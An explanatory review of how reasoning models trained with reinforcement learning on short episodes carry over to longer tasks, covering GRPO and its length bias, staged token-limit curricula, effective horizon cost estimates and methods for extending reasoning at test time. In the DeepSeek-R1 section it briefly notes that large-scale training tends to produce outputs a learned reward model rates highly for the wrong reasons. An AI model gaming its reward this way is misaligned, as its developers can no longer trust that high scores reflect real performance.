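# Generalization from short training episodes to longer tasks in reasoning models and agents

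## What episode length means and why it could set the cost of training

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often at great length, before they answer. Agents are language models that act on an environment, such as a web browser or a folder of code, and read the result before they act again. Developers train both with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode, which many papers call a rollout, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the score.

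Training episodes are limited in length because longer ones use more computing power and make the developer wait longer for each score. Users bring proofs, software projects and research questions that may need far more work than any training episode allowed. A model's abilities and the cost of training it depend partly on how much of what it learns in short episodes carries over to long tasks.

### Training on checkable answers

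Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of longer ones. A model generates one token at a time, and each depends on the tokens before it. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once, including both the prompt and the output. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and this also takes up room in the window. Developers also limit how many tokens the model may generate in one training episode. If a chain of thought reaches that limit before the model gives an answer, generation stops and the episode normally counts as a failure.

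*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives an unusually full account of such training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on maths, coding and logic problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, and it runs tests on code. The model earns one reward for a correct result and another, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. Neither reward depends on the quality of the reasoning. A reward that arrives only at the end and depends on the result is called an outcome reward. DeepSeek preferred to base this reward on a program's checks rather than a neural network's judgement, because large-scale training tends to produce outputs that such a network rates highly for the wrong reasons.

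The algorithm is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each question the model writes a group of attempts, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer, and consider only the reward for correctness, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the four correct attempts more likely and those of the other twelve less likely. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +3.87, and the update would have weighted its tokens more heavily.

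Comparing attempts within the group replaces a critic, a second network that older methods train to predict scores. But *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a different update rule, points out that the estimate is only as informative as the size of the group and the variety of its rewards allow. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) traces this weakness mainly to tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

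Episode length affects this procedure in several ways. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so when a correct chain of thought runs to 20,000 tokens, the update reinforces the false starts along with the step that solved the problem. The two can be separated only by averaging over many attempts. If a problem needs more tokens than the limit allows, all 16 attempts fail and provide no training signal. Longer attempts also take more compute. Each training step in the *DeepSeek-R1* run included 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts in total. With a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt, one step could use up to 16.8 million tokens, and up to twice that after the company doubled the limit late in the run.

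### Tokens, turns and human working time

The length of a task, or its horizon, can mean the number of tokens the model generates, the number of turns it takes, or the time a person would need to do the task. A turn is one action by an agent and the environment's response, such as a command and its output or a click and the page that loads.

An episode can easily be long by one of these measures and short by another. A reasoning model might spend 30,000 tokens on a hard competition problem in a single reply, without interacting with an environment. An agent that starts a six-hour data job, waits and reports the result might need three turns and a few hundred tokens. Another agent, hunting a bug, might take 80 turns and fill its context window mostly with files and error messages, while writing little itself.

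METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures task length in human working time (METR, 2026). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run AI systems on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the chance of success against the human time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%. GPT-4, an older model, had an 80% time horizon of about one minute, according to AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*.

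The curve has only two parameters, so the horizons at 20%, 50% and 80% are not fully independent estimates. METR warns that better results on tasks a model rarely completes can lower its 80% horizon. The time horizon also measures how long tasks take people, which can differ from how long the model works on them. A system with an eight-hour time horizon may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes, and its training need not have included eight-hour episodes.

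*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a forecast of when transformative AI might arrive, uses another unit, the subjective second, to compare machines with people. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second, which for ordinary reading is three or four words, according to Epoch AI's guide to the forecast. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, DeepSeek's limit of 32,768 tokens is about two hours of human reading.

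### More thinking, more steps, longer tasks

"Generalizing to longer tasks" covers at least three achievements, and a model can manage one without the others.

The most modest form of generalization to longer episodes is thinking longer about the same problem, with a higher token limit than the model had in training. Ideally, its accuracy keeps rising because it uses the extra tokens to check its work or try another approach. *e3* (2025), a paper on teaching models to explore within a single answer, identifies this steady improvement as the true benefit of extra computation at inference.

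A task can get longer by having more steps of the same kind. For example, a model that learned addition on numbers of up to ten digits might have to add numbers of fifty digits, using only steps it already knows. Succeeding at the longer problem is horizon generalization. Cotra thought it likely that a large enough model, trained on arithmetic problems of increasing size, would eventually solve arbitrarily large ones perfectly, because the rules of arithmetic are the most natural way to do well on problems of many sizes. A higher token limit does not guarantee this. One mistake in a carried digit can make the whole sum wrong, so each step needs to be more reliable in a longer problem.

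A month of work on a software product is more than a few hundred half-hour tasks in a row, because it involves decisions that rarely come up in half an hour, such as what to write down for later, when to drop a plan, or which of last week's results to distrust. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, illustrated this with an older version of Anthropic's model Claude playing the video game Pokémon. Although no single move in the game is hard, Claude spent hours in levels that a person could finish in minutes, and often forgot where it was or repeated what it had already done.

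The group attributes people's ability to complete long projects to memory, organization, planning and the ability to learn new skills, which together let them treat a big project as a set of smaller goals. A model that acquired these abilities might then need little further training to go from a year-long task to a much longer one. This gives some hope for generalization, but many short tasks don't exercise these abilities, so they can't teach them.

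### When a model extrapolates

For tokens there is an exact definition. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, write H_train for the token limit in training and H_test for the limit in use. Training maximizes the expected reward on the training problems, on condition that no attempt exceeds H_train. Test performance is the expected reward on a different set of problems under the limit H_test, which may be far larger. The model extrapolates if

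test performance at H_test > test performance at H_train.

Suppose a model trained with a limit of 16,000 tokens solves 40% of a test set at that length. It extrapolates if it solves more than 40% at 64,000 tokens, for example 48%. This requirement is fairly weak because it compares the model only with itself at the shorter limit, not with a model trained at 64,000 tokens from the start. Part of the gain may also come from attempts that were close to an answer when the shorter limit cut them off.

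Wu and colleagues give two reasons why good performance at H_train does not guarantee extrapolation. Only attempts that finish within H_train can earn a reward, so training favours chains of thought that stop early, even when more work would help. A model that runs past H_train also has to continue from text longer than any it produced in training, and its reasoning then often becomes verbose and repetitive.

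Developers could raise H_train until it equals H_test, but the next set of problems may need even more tokens. Memory and compute use also rise steeply with response length, and training becomes less effective. These problems are a practical nuisance for chains of thought, but they could determine whether developers can afford to train on tasks that last days or months.

### Effective horizon length

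Concern about training cost predates reasoning models. Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. Her estimate depended heavily on what she called the effective horizon length, which is how much data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

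In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, she explained the idea more simply by asking what counts as one data point. For a language model, it may be a single word, with immediate feedback on the prediction. For a model that plays the strategy game StarCraft, it may be a ten-minute game that ends in a win or a loss. It may also be an hour spent on a college maths problem before checking the answer. In the extreme case, which resembles evolution, it is an animal's life, and the feedback is whether it reproduced.

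A long horizon is different from a noisy signal. In Cotra's example, if a developer tells an image classifier only some of the time whether it was right, the classifier needs more images, but it can process them all in parallel. The steps of making coffee, such as walking to the kitchen, putting the pot on, waiting and pouring, have to happen in order. The developer can't score the result until the sequence ends, unless they invent a reward for the steps along the way.

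The effective horizon can be shorter than the episode. A game of Dota 2, an online battle game, takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes. Cotra attributed this largely to the system's skill in fast combat, which made up for mediocre strategy. When an outcome reward is the only feedback, though, the length of the episode is the natural first guess for the effective horizon.

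In Cotra's estimate, the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the effective horizon length, because each data point lasts as long as the feedback loop. A one-week loop is 604,800 times as long as a one-second loop. Ten million data points add up to about 116 days of experience if each lasts one second, and about 190,000 years if each lasts one week. Copies of a model can gather that experience in parallel and faster than a person could, but the developer still has to pay for all of it.

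Cotra worked through a smaller case, a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour, she estimated that training would take about 2×10^25 arithmetic operations and cost $200 million at what she considered optimistic prices for 2020. With a horizon of one second and everything else unchanged, the same calculation gives about $55,000.

For transformative AI, she considered any length from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and named this as her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for the long end is that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and natural selection shaped that ability over generations that each lasted months or years. Long episodes are also a practical obstacle to training. AI Futures Project points out that a billion video games of ten hours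 each would take ten billion hours to play. Founding a company or running a political campaign takes far longer than a game.

All this assumes that a model must train on episodes as long as the tasks it will later do. Cotra doubted that this is always necessary, for several reasons that included her arithmetic example. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by an Epoch researcher, estimates that the feedback loop for running a company is up to eight orders of magnitude longer than the one for balancing a pole on one's hand. But it suggests that developers could do most of the training on short tasks and add only a little on long ones.

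Even a small share of long episodes can make training much more expensive. If one data point in 10,000 lasts a week and the rest last a second, the average is about one minute. Training then costs about 60 times as much as it would with one-second episodes alone, though nearly 10,000 times less than with week-long episodes alone. If only one data point in a million lasts a week, the average falls to 1.6 seconds, and almost all of the 600,000-fold difference in cost between week-long and one-second episodes disappears. The cost of training therefore depends on how many long episodes a model still needs once it has learned what short ones can teach.

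## How chains of thought grow in training and how token limits are raised in stages

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a model that had learned only to predict text, with no worked solutions to imitate and no reward for writing at length. Its chains of thought still grew longer as training went on. Later teams guided this growth, and tried to reduce the compute it required, by starting with a low token limit and raising it in stages. To judge how far such runs show that short training generalizes to longer tasks, we need to know why the chains grow and what each stage adds.

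### The growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's average response to training problems grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands over 10,400 training steps. In the same period, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The responses also came to include more words that suggest reflection. DeepSeek counted ten such words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many of them as at the start of training. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as evidence that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

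Another possible cause of the late rise of "wait" is a higher token limit. At step 8,200 the company raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped. A model that doubted its work and started again after 30,000 tokens had little room to finish under the old limit, but under the new one it could reach an answer and earn a reward. The jump also suggests that the old limit had limited the model's performance, at least on the problems that needed the longest attempts.

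### Why longer attempts can win

The simplest explanation for the growth is that training selects for habits that make an attempt more likely to be right, and those habits take up tokens. GRPO does this by comparing attempts at the same problem. Suppose that the model checks its result in 8 of 16 attempts, using 3,000 tokens in each, and skips the check in the other 8, using 2,000 in each. If 6 of the checked attempts and 2 of the unchecked ones are right, the update makes checking more likely. The average response then gets longer, although the reward doesn't depend on length.

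If so, responses should lengthen only on tasks where extra reasoning helps. In *Rank-R1* (2025), models learned to rank documents by relevance to a search query. Their rewards rose throughout training, but their responses did not get noticeably longer. The paper suggests this is because the models could already reason fairly well before this training and because ranking passages is easier than maths or coding.

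Selection also implies that length is a by-product of useful work, so rewarding length alone should help little. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several ways of encouraging longer responses. All of them made responses longer, but all except one hurt accuracy. The exception encouraged more reasoning actions instead of more tokens.

A model can show signs of reflection before any reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model. Its answers already contained phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking", so reinforcement learning probably amplified a habit the model had learned from its pretraining text. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, but the researchers found that reflection did not necessarily go with higher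 accuracy. This is a reason not to treat every "wait" as useful work. Reflection could still help, because a model may reflect most on the questions it finds hardest, which would hide any benefit.

### Length bias in GRPO

Some of the growth may have nothing to do with better reasoning. The original version of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution to the update by the attempt's length:

weight of each token = advantage of the attempt / number of tokens in the attempt

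Liu and colleagues showed that this division affects long and short attempts differently. The table compares attempts of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens in the earlier group with 4 correct attempts out of 16, where the advantages were +1.73 for correct attempts and −0.58 for wrong ones. The last column shows the weights under Liu and colleagues' proposed correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), with a token limit of 4,000.

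| Attempt | Weight per token in GRPO (thousandths) | Weight per token in Dr. GRPO (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1.73 | +0.19 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | +0.43 | +0.19 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.06 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −0.14 | −0.06 |

Under GRPO, each token of the long wrong attempt receives a quarter of the penalty that each token of the short one receives. The update discourages short wrong answers more strongly, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the bias favors short ones because they get a larger boost per token.

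Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the token limit, instead of the length of each attempt. This changes the overall size of the weights but removes the differences in weight between long and short attempts that caused the bias. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

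The formula for PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined. Some of the teams that reproduced R1-Zero's growth in length had used these programs. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

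To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition maths, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, responses grew longer as rewards rose. When rewards began to level off, the GRPO model's responses kept getting longer, but Dr. GRPO prevented this continued growth. On five maths benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were also much shorter than the GRPO model's.

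Two other papers report results consistent with this. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) tested two versions of a simpler training method and found that a model trained on both right and wrong attempts wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right ones. *R²PO* (2026) measured the length of answers to 100 grade-school maths questions. After 100 steps of GRPO, correct answers still averaged 212 tokens, while wrong ones had grown from 281 to 295. This 5% increase is small and comes from a small sample, so it is weak evidence by itself.

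The bias may affect length more than ability. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right attempts with training on wrong ones and found the same pattern of accuracy whether or not the bias was corrected.

It is hard to say how much of R1-Zero's growth came from the bias. *DeepSeek-R1* writes its training objective in terms of whole attempts and does not show a division by length. But there is good evidence that chains can lengthen without the bias. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version of GRPO that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which removes the advantage of long wrong answers over short ones. Their model's responses still grew by more than half when they raised the token limit, and its accuracy rose at the same time. Most likely, selection produces real growth and the bias, where present,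 pads the wrong answers.

### A length curriculum step by step

A length curriculum is a training schedule that begins with short episodes and lengthens them in stages. A well-known early one was used to train DeepScaleR, a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters that Luo, Tan and colleagues released in 2025. They started from a small distilled model, which had already learned to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, so it wrote long chains of thought from the first training step.

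The developer first chooses a token limit that many attempts will exceed. DeepScaleR's first limit was about 8,000 tokens (8K). Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *FASTCURL*, examined DeepScaleR's training logs and found that, at the start of training, this limit cut off about 42% of outputs.

When attempts that reach the token limit score zero, the model learns to write more briefly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that the reasoning in these attempts may have been sound up to that point.

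Song and colleagues found that the cut-off responses came mostly from hard problems that needed a long chain of thought and from problems that merely listed many conditions, which the model checked over and over. For example, the model wrote nearly 75,000 characters on a puzzle in which five shoppers have 56 dollars between them and the solver must work out one shopper's share from a list of differences. A tight limit usefully discourages this repeated checking, but it can also make every attempt at a hard problem fail, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

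Once accuracy stops improving, the developer raises the token limit and continues training the same model. Attempts at hard problems now have room to finish, so groups in which every attempt used to fail begin to include a few successes. The developer can repeat this for as long as raising the limit improves accuracy.

DeepScaleR went through three stages, which its model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, lists as follows:

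| Token limit | Training steps | Attempts per step | GPUs | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | up to 1,040 | 1,024 | 8 | 22.9% to 33% |
| 16K | 1,040 to 1,520 | 2,048 | 32 | 33% to 43% |
| 24K | from 1,520 | 2,048 | 32 | 38% to 43% |

The first stage may have improved the model less than its ten-point rise suggests. Song and colleagues report a score of 28.8% for the distilled model before any of this training, with a test limit of 32,768 tokens, and the card's lower starting figure may reflect a shorter limit. The last stage starts from 38%, below the 43% that the second stage had reached, and ends at 43% again. Most of the improvement on this benchmark had therefore come by the end of the 16K stage.

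### What the claimed saving compares

Training DeepScaleR took 3,800 GPU-hours on A100s, a type of chip common in AI training. Luo and colleagues estimate that directly replicating DeepSeek's experiments would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours, even for a model this small, and so claim an 18.42-fold reduction.

The alternative that needs more compute in this comparison trains with a context of at least 32K tokens for about 8,000 steps. Song and colleagues count about 1,750 steps for DeepScaleR. If these counts are accurate, taking fewer steps accounts for a factor of about 4.6 in the compute saved, and using less compute per step accounts for the remaining factor of 4.

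The length curriculum accounts for only part of either factor. Luo and colleagues credit the saving to both the curriculum and the use of a distilled model, which had learned a good deal about long reasoning before the 3,800 hours of training began. The total excludes the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, from which that model was distilled. To isolate the effect of the stages, one would have to train the same distilled model with a 24K limit throughout and compare the compute needed to reach the same accuracy.

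Lowering the token limit also saves less compute than the size of the cut suggests, because compute depends on how many tokens the model writes, not on the limit. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* describes two projects that kept a single limit. Responses settled at about 9K tokens in Light-R1, which allowed 24K, and at about 5K in DAPO, which allowed 16K. Cutting off the longest attempts still helps, since generation took up around 80% of the training time in *AceReason-Nemotron*, but lowering the limit from 24K to 8K does not cut the compute for a training step to a third.

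### What happens when the limit changes

In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen and colleagues at Nvidia trained distilled models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 49,000 maths problems, raising the token limit from 8K to 16K, 24K and finally 32K.

With an 8K-token limit, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse at first because it had to compress its reasoning to fit, and it took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. When the researchers raised the limit to 16K, its average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. Both then levelled off. The later stages showed a similar pattern.

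The model's 55% at the start of the 16K stage was almost the same as its 55.5% before any reinforcement learning. A thousand or more steps at 8K had taught it to reach that score with shorter responses, but had brought no net gain in accuracy on this test. The seven-point gain came only after training moved to the higher limit. A higher token limit in the test is unlikely to explain the gain, since the team's standard test allowed 32,768 tokens.

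The average response was only 4,000 tokens when the limit rose from 8K to 16K, so most attempts already fitted. The new limit must have affected training through the minority that did not fit, probably attempts at the harder problems. Rewards for these attempts then changed the model's behaviour enough to raise the average length.

Harder problems also account for some of the apparent gains from a length curriculum. At the start of the 24K stage, the model scored 62.2% on AIME 2024. Training on the full set of problems at the new limit raised this only to 63.3%. When Chen and colleagues kept just the 2,200 problems that the model had solved in at most 6 of 16 attempts, accuracy reached 65.9%, so most of the gain in that stage depended on the choice of problems as well as the extra length.

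### How to treat attempts that hit the limit

Scoring every cut-off attempt as a failure may teach the model to avoid reasoning that would have worked with a higher token limit. The usual alternative is masking, also called overlong filtering, which leaves these attempts out of the update.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to *AceReason-Nemotron*, used both methods of handling cut-off attempts in turn. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths at limits of 24K, 32K and 40K tokens. At the start of the 24K stage, 30% to 50% of attempts were cut off. Scoring so many attempts zero risked a sharp fall in accuracy and unstable training, so the researchers left them out of the update. After about 100 steps, the share of cut-off attempts fell to around 15%. At 32K the researchers returned to scoring these attempts zero, which pushed the model to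 fit its reasoning within the limit.

Skywork-OR1, another maths and coding project, raised its token limit in stages up to 32K and also tested masking. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, masking did not improve progress in the later stages, and the team decided against it. The two results are compatible because masking matters most when the limit cuts off a large share of attempts, as at the start of a compression stage, and helps less once most attempts finish.

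The choice between failing and masking cut-off attempts also affects what the model learns in a stage. If these attempts count as failures, the model learns both to solve problems and to finish within the token limit. If they are masked, it gets no direct penalty for running over, although it still earns rewards only for attempts that end within the limit.

### Whether the stages are necessary

In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on identical data with three schedules of token limits: 8K, then 16K, then 24K; 16K, then 24K; and 24K throughout. They compared accuracy on AIME 2024 at equal GPU hours. The run that started at 16K was ahead at first because it avoided the early drop, but the run that started at 8K caught up during its 16K stage and stayed ahead from then on. Training at 24K from the start took much longer and improved accuracy very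 little.

This comparison supports training distilled models in stages, since they tend to begin with long, repetitive chains of thought. A short first stage removes some of the repetition, so every later step takes less compute. However, the comparison covers only one model and one benchmark of 30 problems, and other projects got better results with different schedules.

Song and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model through the same 8K, 16K and 24K stages as DeepScaleR, but ordered the data by the length of the problem statement. They then tried several token limits for a fourth stage, chose the best, and did the same for a fifth. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

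| Stage | Starting score | Limit of 8K | Limit of 16K | Limit of 24K | Limit of 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 55.0% | not tried | 57.5% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| Fifth | 57.5% | 53.5% | 56.7% | 55.6% | not tried |

A limit of 16K worked best both times. Responses had averaged only 6,000 to 7,000 tokens in the 24K stage, so higher limits didn't affect the typical response. Song and colleagues suggest that the higher limits mostly encouraged repetitive thinking, and that another period of compression improved the reasoning. But lowering the limit to 8K again in the fifth stage reduced the score by four points, even though the test allowed 32,768 tokens.

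The results for 16K, 24K and 32K differ by only about one point, and gaps this small between length schedules are hard to interpret because other settings had larger effects. When the team kept the fifth stage at 16K but trained for longer and removed two terms from the training objective, the average rose to 61.6%. One of these terms penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself, and the other rewards variety in its choice of tokens.

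*Nemotron-Cascade* contains evidence both for and against raising token limits in stages. For maths, its 8-billion-parameter model went through all three stages, but the 14-billion-parameter model, which was more accurate to begin with, started at 28K and moved straight to 40K. Wang and colleagues skipped the lower limit to avoid an initial drop in accuracy. For competitive programming, they trained the finished maths model with a single limit of between 44K and 48K tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, rose from 70.6% to 75.3%. The earlier maths stages may have prepared the model for this limit, since it already wrote long chains of thought that usually finished.

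The same project did find that training on software repair went worse without a short first stage, but there the researchers varied the length of the input. The model read code files and wrote a correction, with its output limited to 16K tokens throughout. Starting with 24K tokens of input gave worse final results than starting with 16K and increasing it later. Wang and colleagues think the model first had to learn to connect information across fewer files. This result supports a curriculum for reading long inputs, but it gives little evidence about the length of a chain of thought.

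Other developers have kept one high limit throughout training. Light-R1 used 24K tokens, and its 14-billion-parameter model scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 78.6% for Chen and colleagues' staged model of the same size. The two projects also differed in data and training methods, so the gap cannot be attributed to the stages.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with one high token limit for most of the run. It didn't need a low limit early on because the model's responses began at a few hundred tokens and lengthened only as training made longer reasoning worthwhile. This natural growth served as a curriculum. A distilled model starts with long responses, so developers have to shorten them first if they want early training to use little compute.

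### How much training still happens at the higher limit

Each stage of a length curriculum trains the model at the new limit. When accuracy improves after the limit rises from 8K to 16K tokens, the model has already been trained on attempts of up to 16K tokens. The result shows that short training prepares the model well for longer training, but not whether the longer training was necessary.

Much of the training took place above the first token limit. DeepScaleR's training included about 1.1 million attempts at the 8K limit (1,040 steps with 1,024 attempts each) and roughly 1.5 million at 16K and 24K (about 710 steps with 2,048 attempts each). Nearly three-fifths of all attempts, and probably an even larger share of the tokens, therefore came above the 8K limit. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, the 500 steps in which accuracy rose from 55% to 62% involved about a million attempts, compared with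 one or two million for the recovery at 8K.

The highest token limits further improved accuracy on hard problems. After the 32K stage, the 8-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron-Cascade* solved 99% of the easy AIME problems and 85% of the medium ones, but less than 30% of the hard ones. Wang and colleagues noticed that the model was not making full use of the 64K tokens they allowed in tests, so they added a 40K stage to encourage longer reasoning. Accuracy on the hard problems rose to about 40%, and accuracy on the easy and medium ones stayed high. This suggests that training at 32K had not taught the model everything it needed for longer reasoning.

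The later stages were affordable because the limits rose so little. DeepScaleR's final limit was three times its first, and *AceReason-Nemotron*'s was four times. At those ratios, a developer can run half of all attempts at the longer length and still spend less than if every attempt were that long. If the final task were a thousand times as long as the first, the same mix would cost about 500 times as much as training on short episodes alone. None of these runs tested whether a much smaller share of long attempts would be enough. The direct test of generalization to longer tasks is to stop raising the limit in training, raise it only in use, and see whether accuracy keeps improving.

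## Reasoning beyond the token limit used in training

A developer can test a finished model beyond its training limit by changing only the maximum number of tokens, for example to two, four or eight times the number allowed in training. The model still writes a single unbroken chain of thought. In most published tests, accuracy rises at first as the limit increases and then levels off. Training at a low limit can also leave a model less accurate at long lengths than it was before that training.

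### What training optimizes and what the test measures

In symbols, the two objectives that Wu and colleagues compare are:

training: maximize E[r(y, z)] on problems from D_train, with |z| ≤ H_train

use: measure E[r(y, z)] on problems from D_test, with |z| ≤ H_test

Here z is the model's attempt, |z| is its length in tokens, y is the correct answer, r is the reward, and E is the average over problems and attempts.

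Suppose the training limit is 8,000 tokens and, after 7,000, the model has an answer with a 30% chance of being right. Checking it would take another 3,000 tokens and raise that chance to 60%. Stopping has an expected reward of 0.3, while a model that checks runs over the limit and gets no reward, so training makes stopping more likely. When the model is later given 32,000 tokens, it has learned to answer without checking, even though checking would double its accuracy.

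Raising the token limit doesn't help a model that always stops before reaching it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, almost all responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small Alibaba model, ended within 16K tokens.

A model that does continue past the training limit is working from longer text than it saw in training. Wu and colleagues point out that this would do no harm if the model had learned a general operation that it could repeat indefinitely, such as checking its latest answer and trying again if the check fails. They think it is unclear whether reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems can teach such an operation.

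### Open models between 16K and 32K tokens

*e3* tested ten open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2025. Each model wrote 16 responses to every problem, with a limit of about 32K tokens, which the paper puts at roughly 1.5 to 2 times the models' training limits. The researchers then cut the same responses to shorter lengths and counted how many had already reached the right answer. Nearly all the models became more accurate as the limit rose to 16K, but improved little from 16K to 32K.

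The models tuned with reinforcement learning did not extrapolate much better than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had only imitated solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. This is surprising, because imitation should teach a model to stop at the lengths it has seen. The *e3* team suspects that R1's solutions varied enough in length to prevent this. Another possible explanation is that some of the solutions it imitated were about 32K tokens long, since DeepSeek allowed at least 32,768 tokens when it trained R1-Zero.

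### Making a model continue with "Wait"

If models stop too early, the simplest remedy is to prevent them from stopping. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *s1* with a method they called budget forcing. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and involved no reinforcement learning. During generation, whenever the model produced the marker that ends its thinking, a program replaced the marker with "Wait" and the model continued. The program could also insert the marker itself to make the model answer sooner.

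In one example, the model had to count the letter r in "raspberry". It counted two and tried to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question, spelled the word out again and found three.

Budget forcing raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.6%. The gain on AIME flattened by the sixth "Wait", and suppressing the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Even at the highest setting, the model averaged only 7,320 tokens of thinking on AIME, less than DeepScaleR's first training limit. The experiment therefore shows that a model can benefit from continuing past the point where it would have stopped, but it provides little evidence about chains several times as long as those in training.

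*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that adding "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. On most problems the models hardly changed their answers and often repeated themselves, while on some they switched back and forth between answers. The paper attributes most of the apparent improvement with length to the other half of budget forcing, which cuts a model's thinking short. This lowers accuracy, so a chart of accuracy against tokens slopes upward even if thinking beyond the natural stopping point adds nothing.

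### Rewarding progress within a chain

In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied why extra reasoning often fails to help. They split a distilled 32-billion-parameter model's chains of thought on 40 competition problems at the places where the model changed course with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They then stopped the model at successive points and made it answer from its reasoning so far.

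Accuracy rose steadily in chains with 6 to 10 segments, but often stalled and sometimes fell in chains with 41 to 45. Long chains tend to come from hard problems, which could explain low accuracy at every point. But stopping the long chains early, sampling several answers from the reasoning so far and taking the most common one gave better results than letting the model continue.

An outcome reward can't discourage this, because it gives the same credit to every segment of a successful chain, useful or not. Qu and colleagues' method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning, adds a reward for progress:

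progress of a segment = chance of a right answer if the model stops after it − chance if the model stops before it

If the model answers correctly in 4 of 20 trials before a segment and 7 of 20 after it, the segment's progress is 0.15. The aim is a model that keeps getting closer to the answer whatever the token limit is.

Qu and colleagues trained with a 16K-token limit and tested on AIME 2025 with budget forcing. Each extension added up to 2,048 tokens, so eight extensions raised the limit to about 32K. To avoid loops, they alternated "Wait" with phrases such as "But hold on".

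One experiment applied STaR, a method in which a model learns to imitate its own successful attempts, to a 7-billion-parameter model, with and without the progress criterion. The version with the criterion did better than both plain STaR and the original model after two, four and six extensions, but its accuracy dipped at eight. Plain STaR lost accuracy throughout. Another experiment used reinforcement learning to train DeepScaleR further. The progress reward gave the model a higher starting accuracy, but the extensions then affected it much as they affected the models trained without the reward. The evidence that rewarding progress improves extrapolation therefore comes mainly from the 7-billion-parameter model, where the benefit did not last to twice the training limit.

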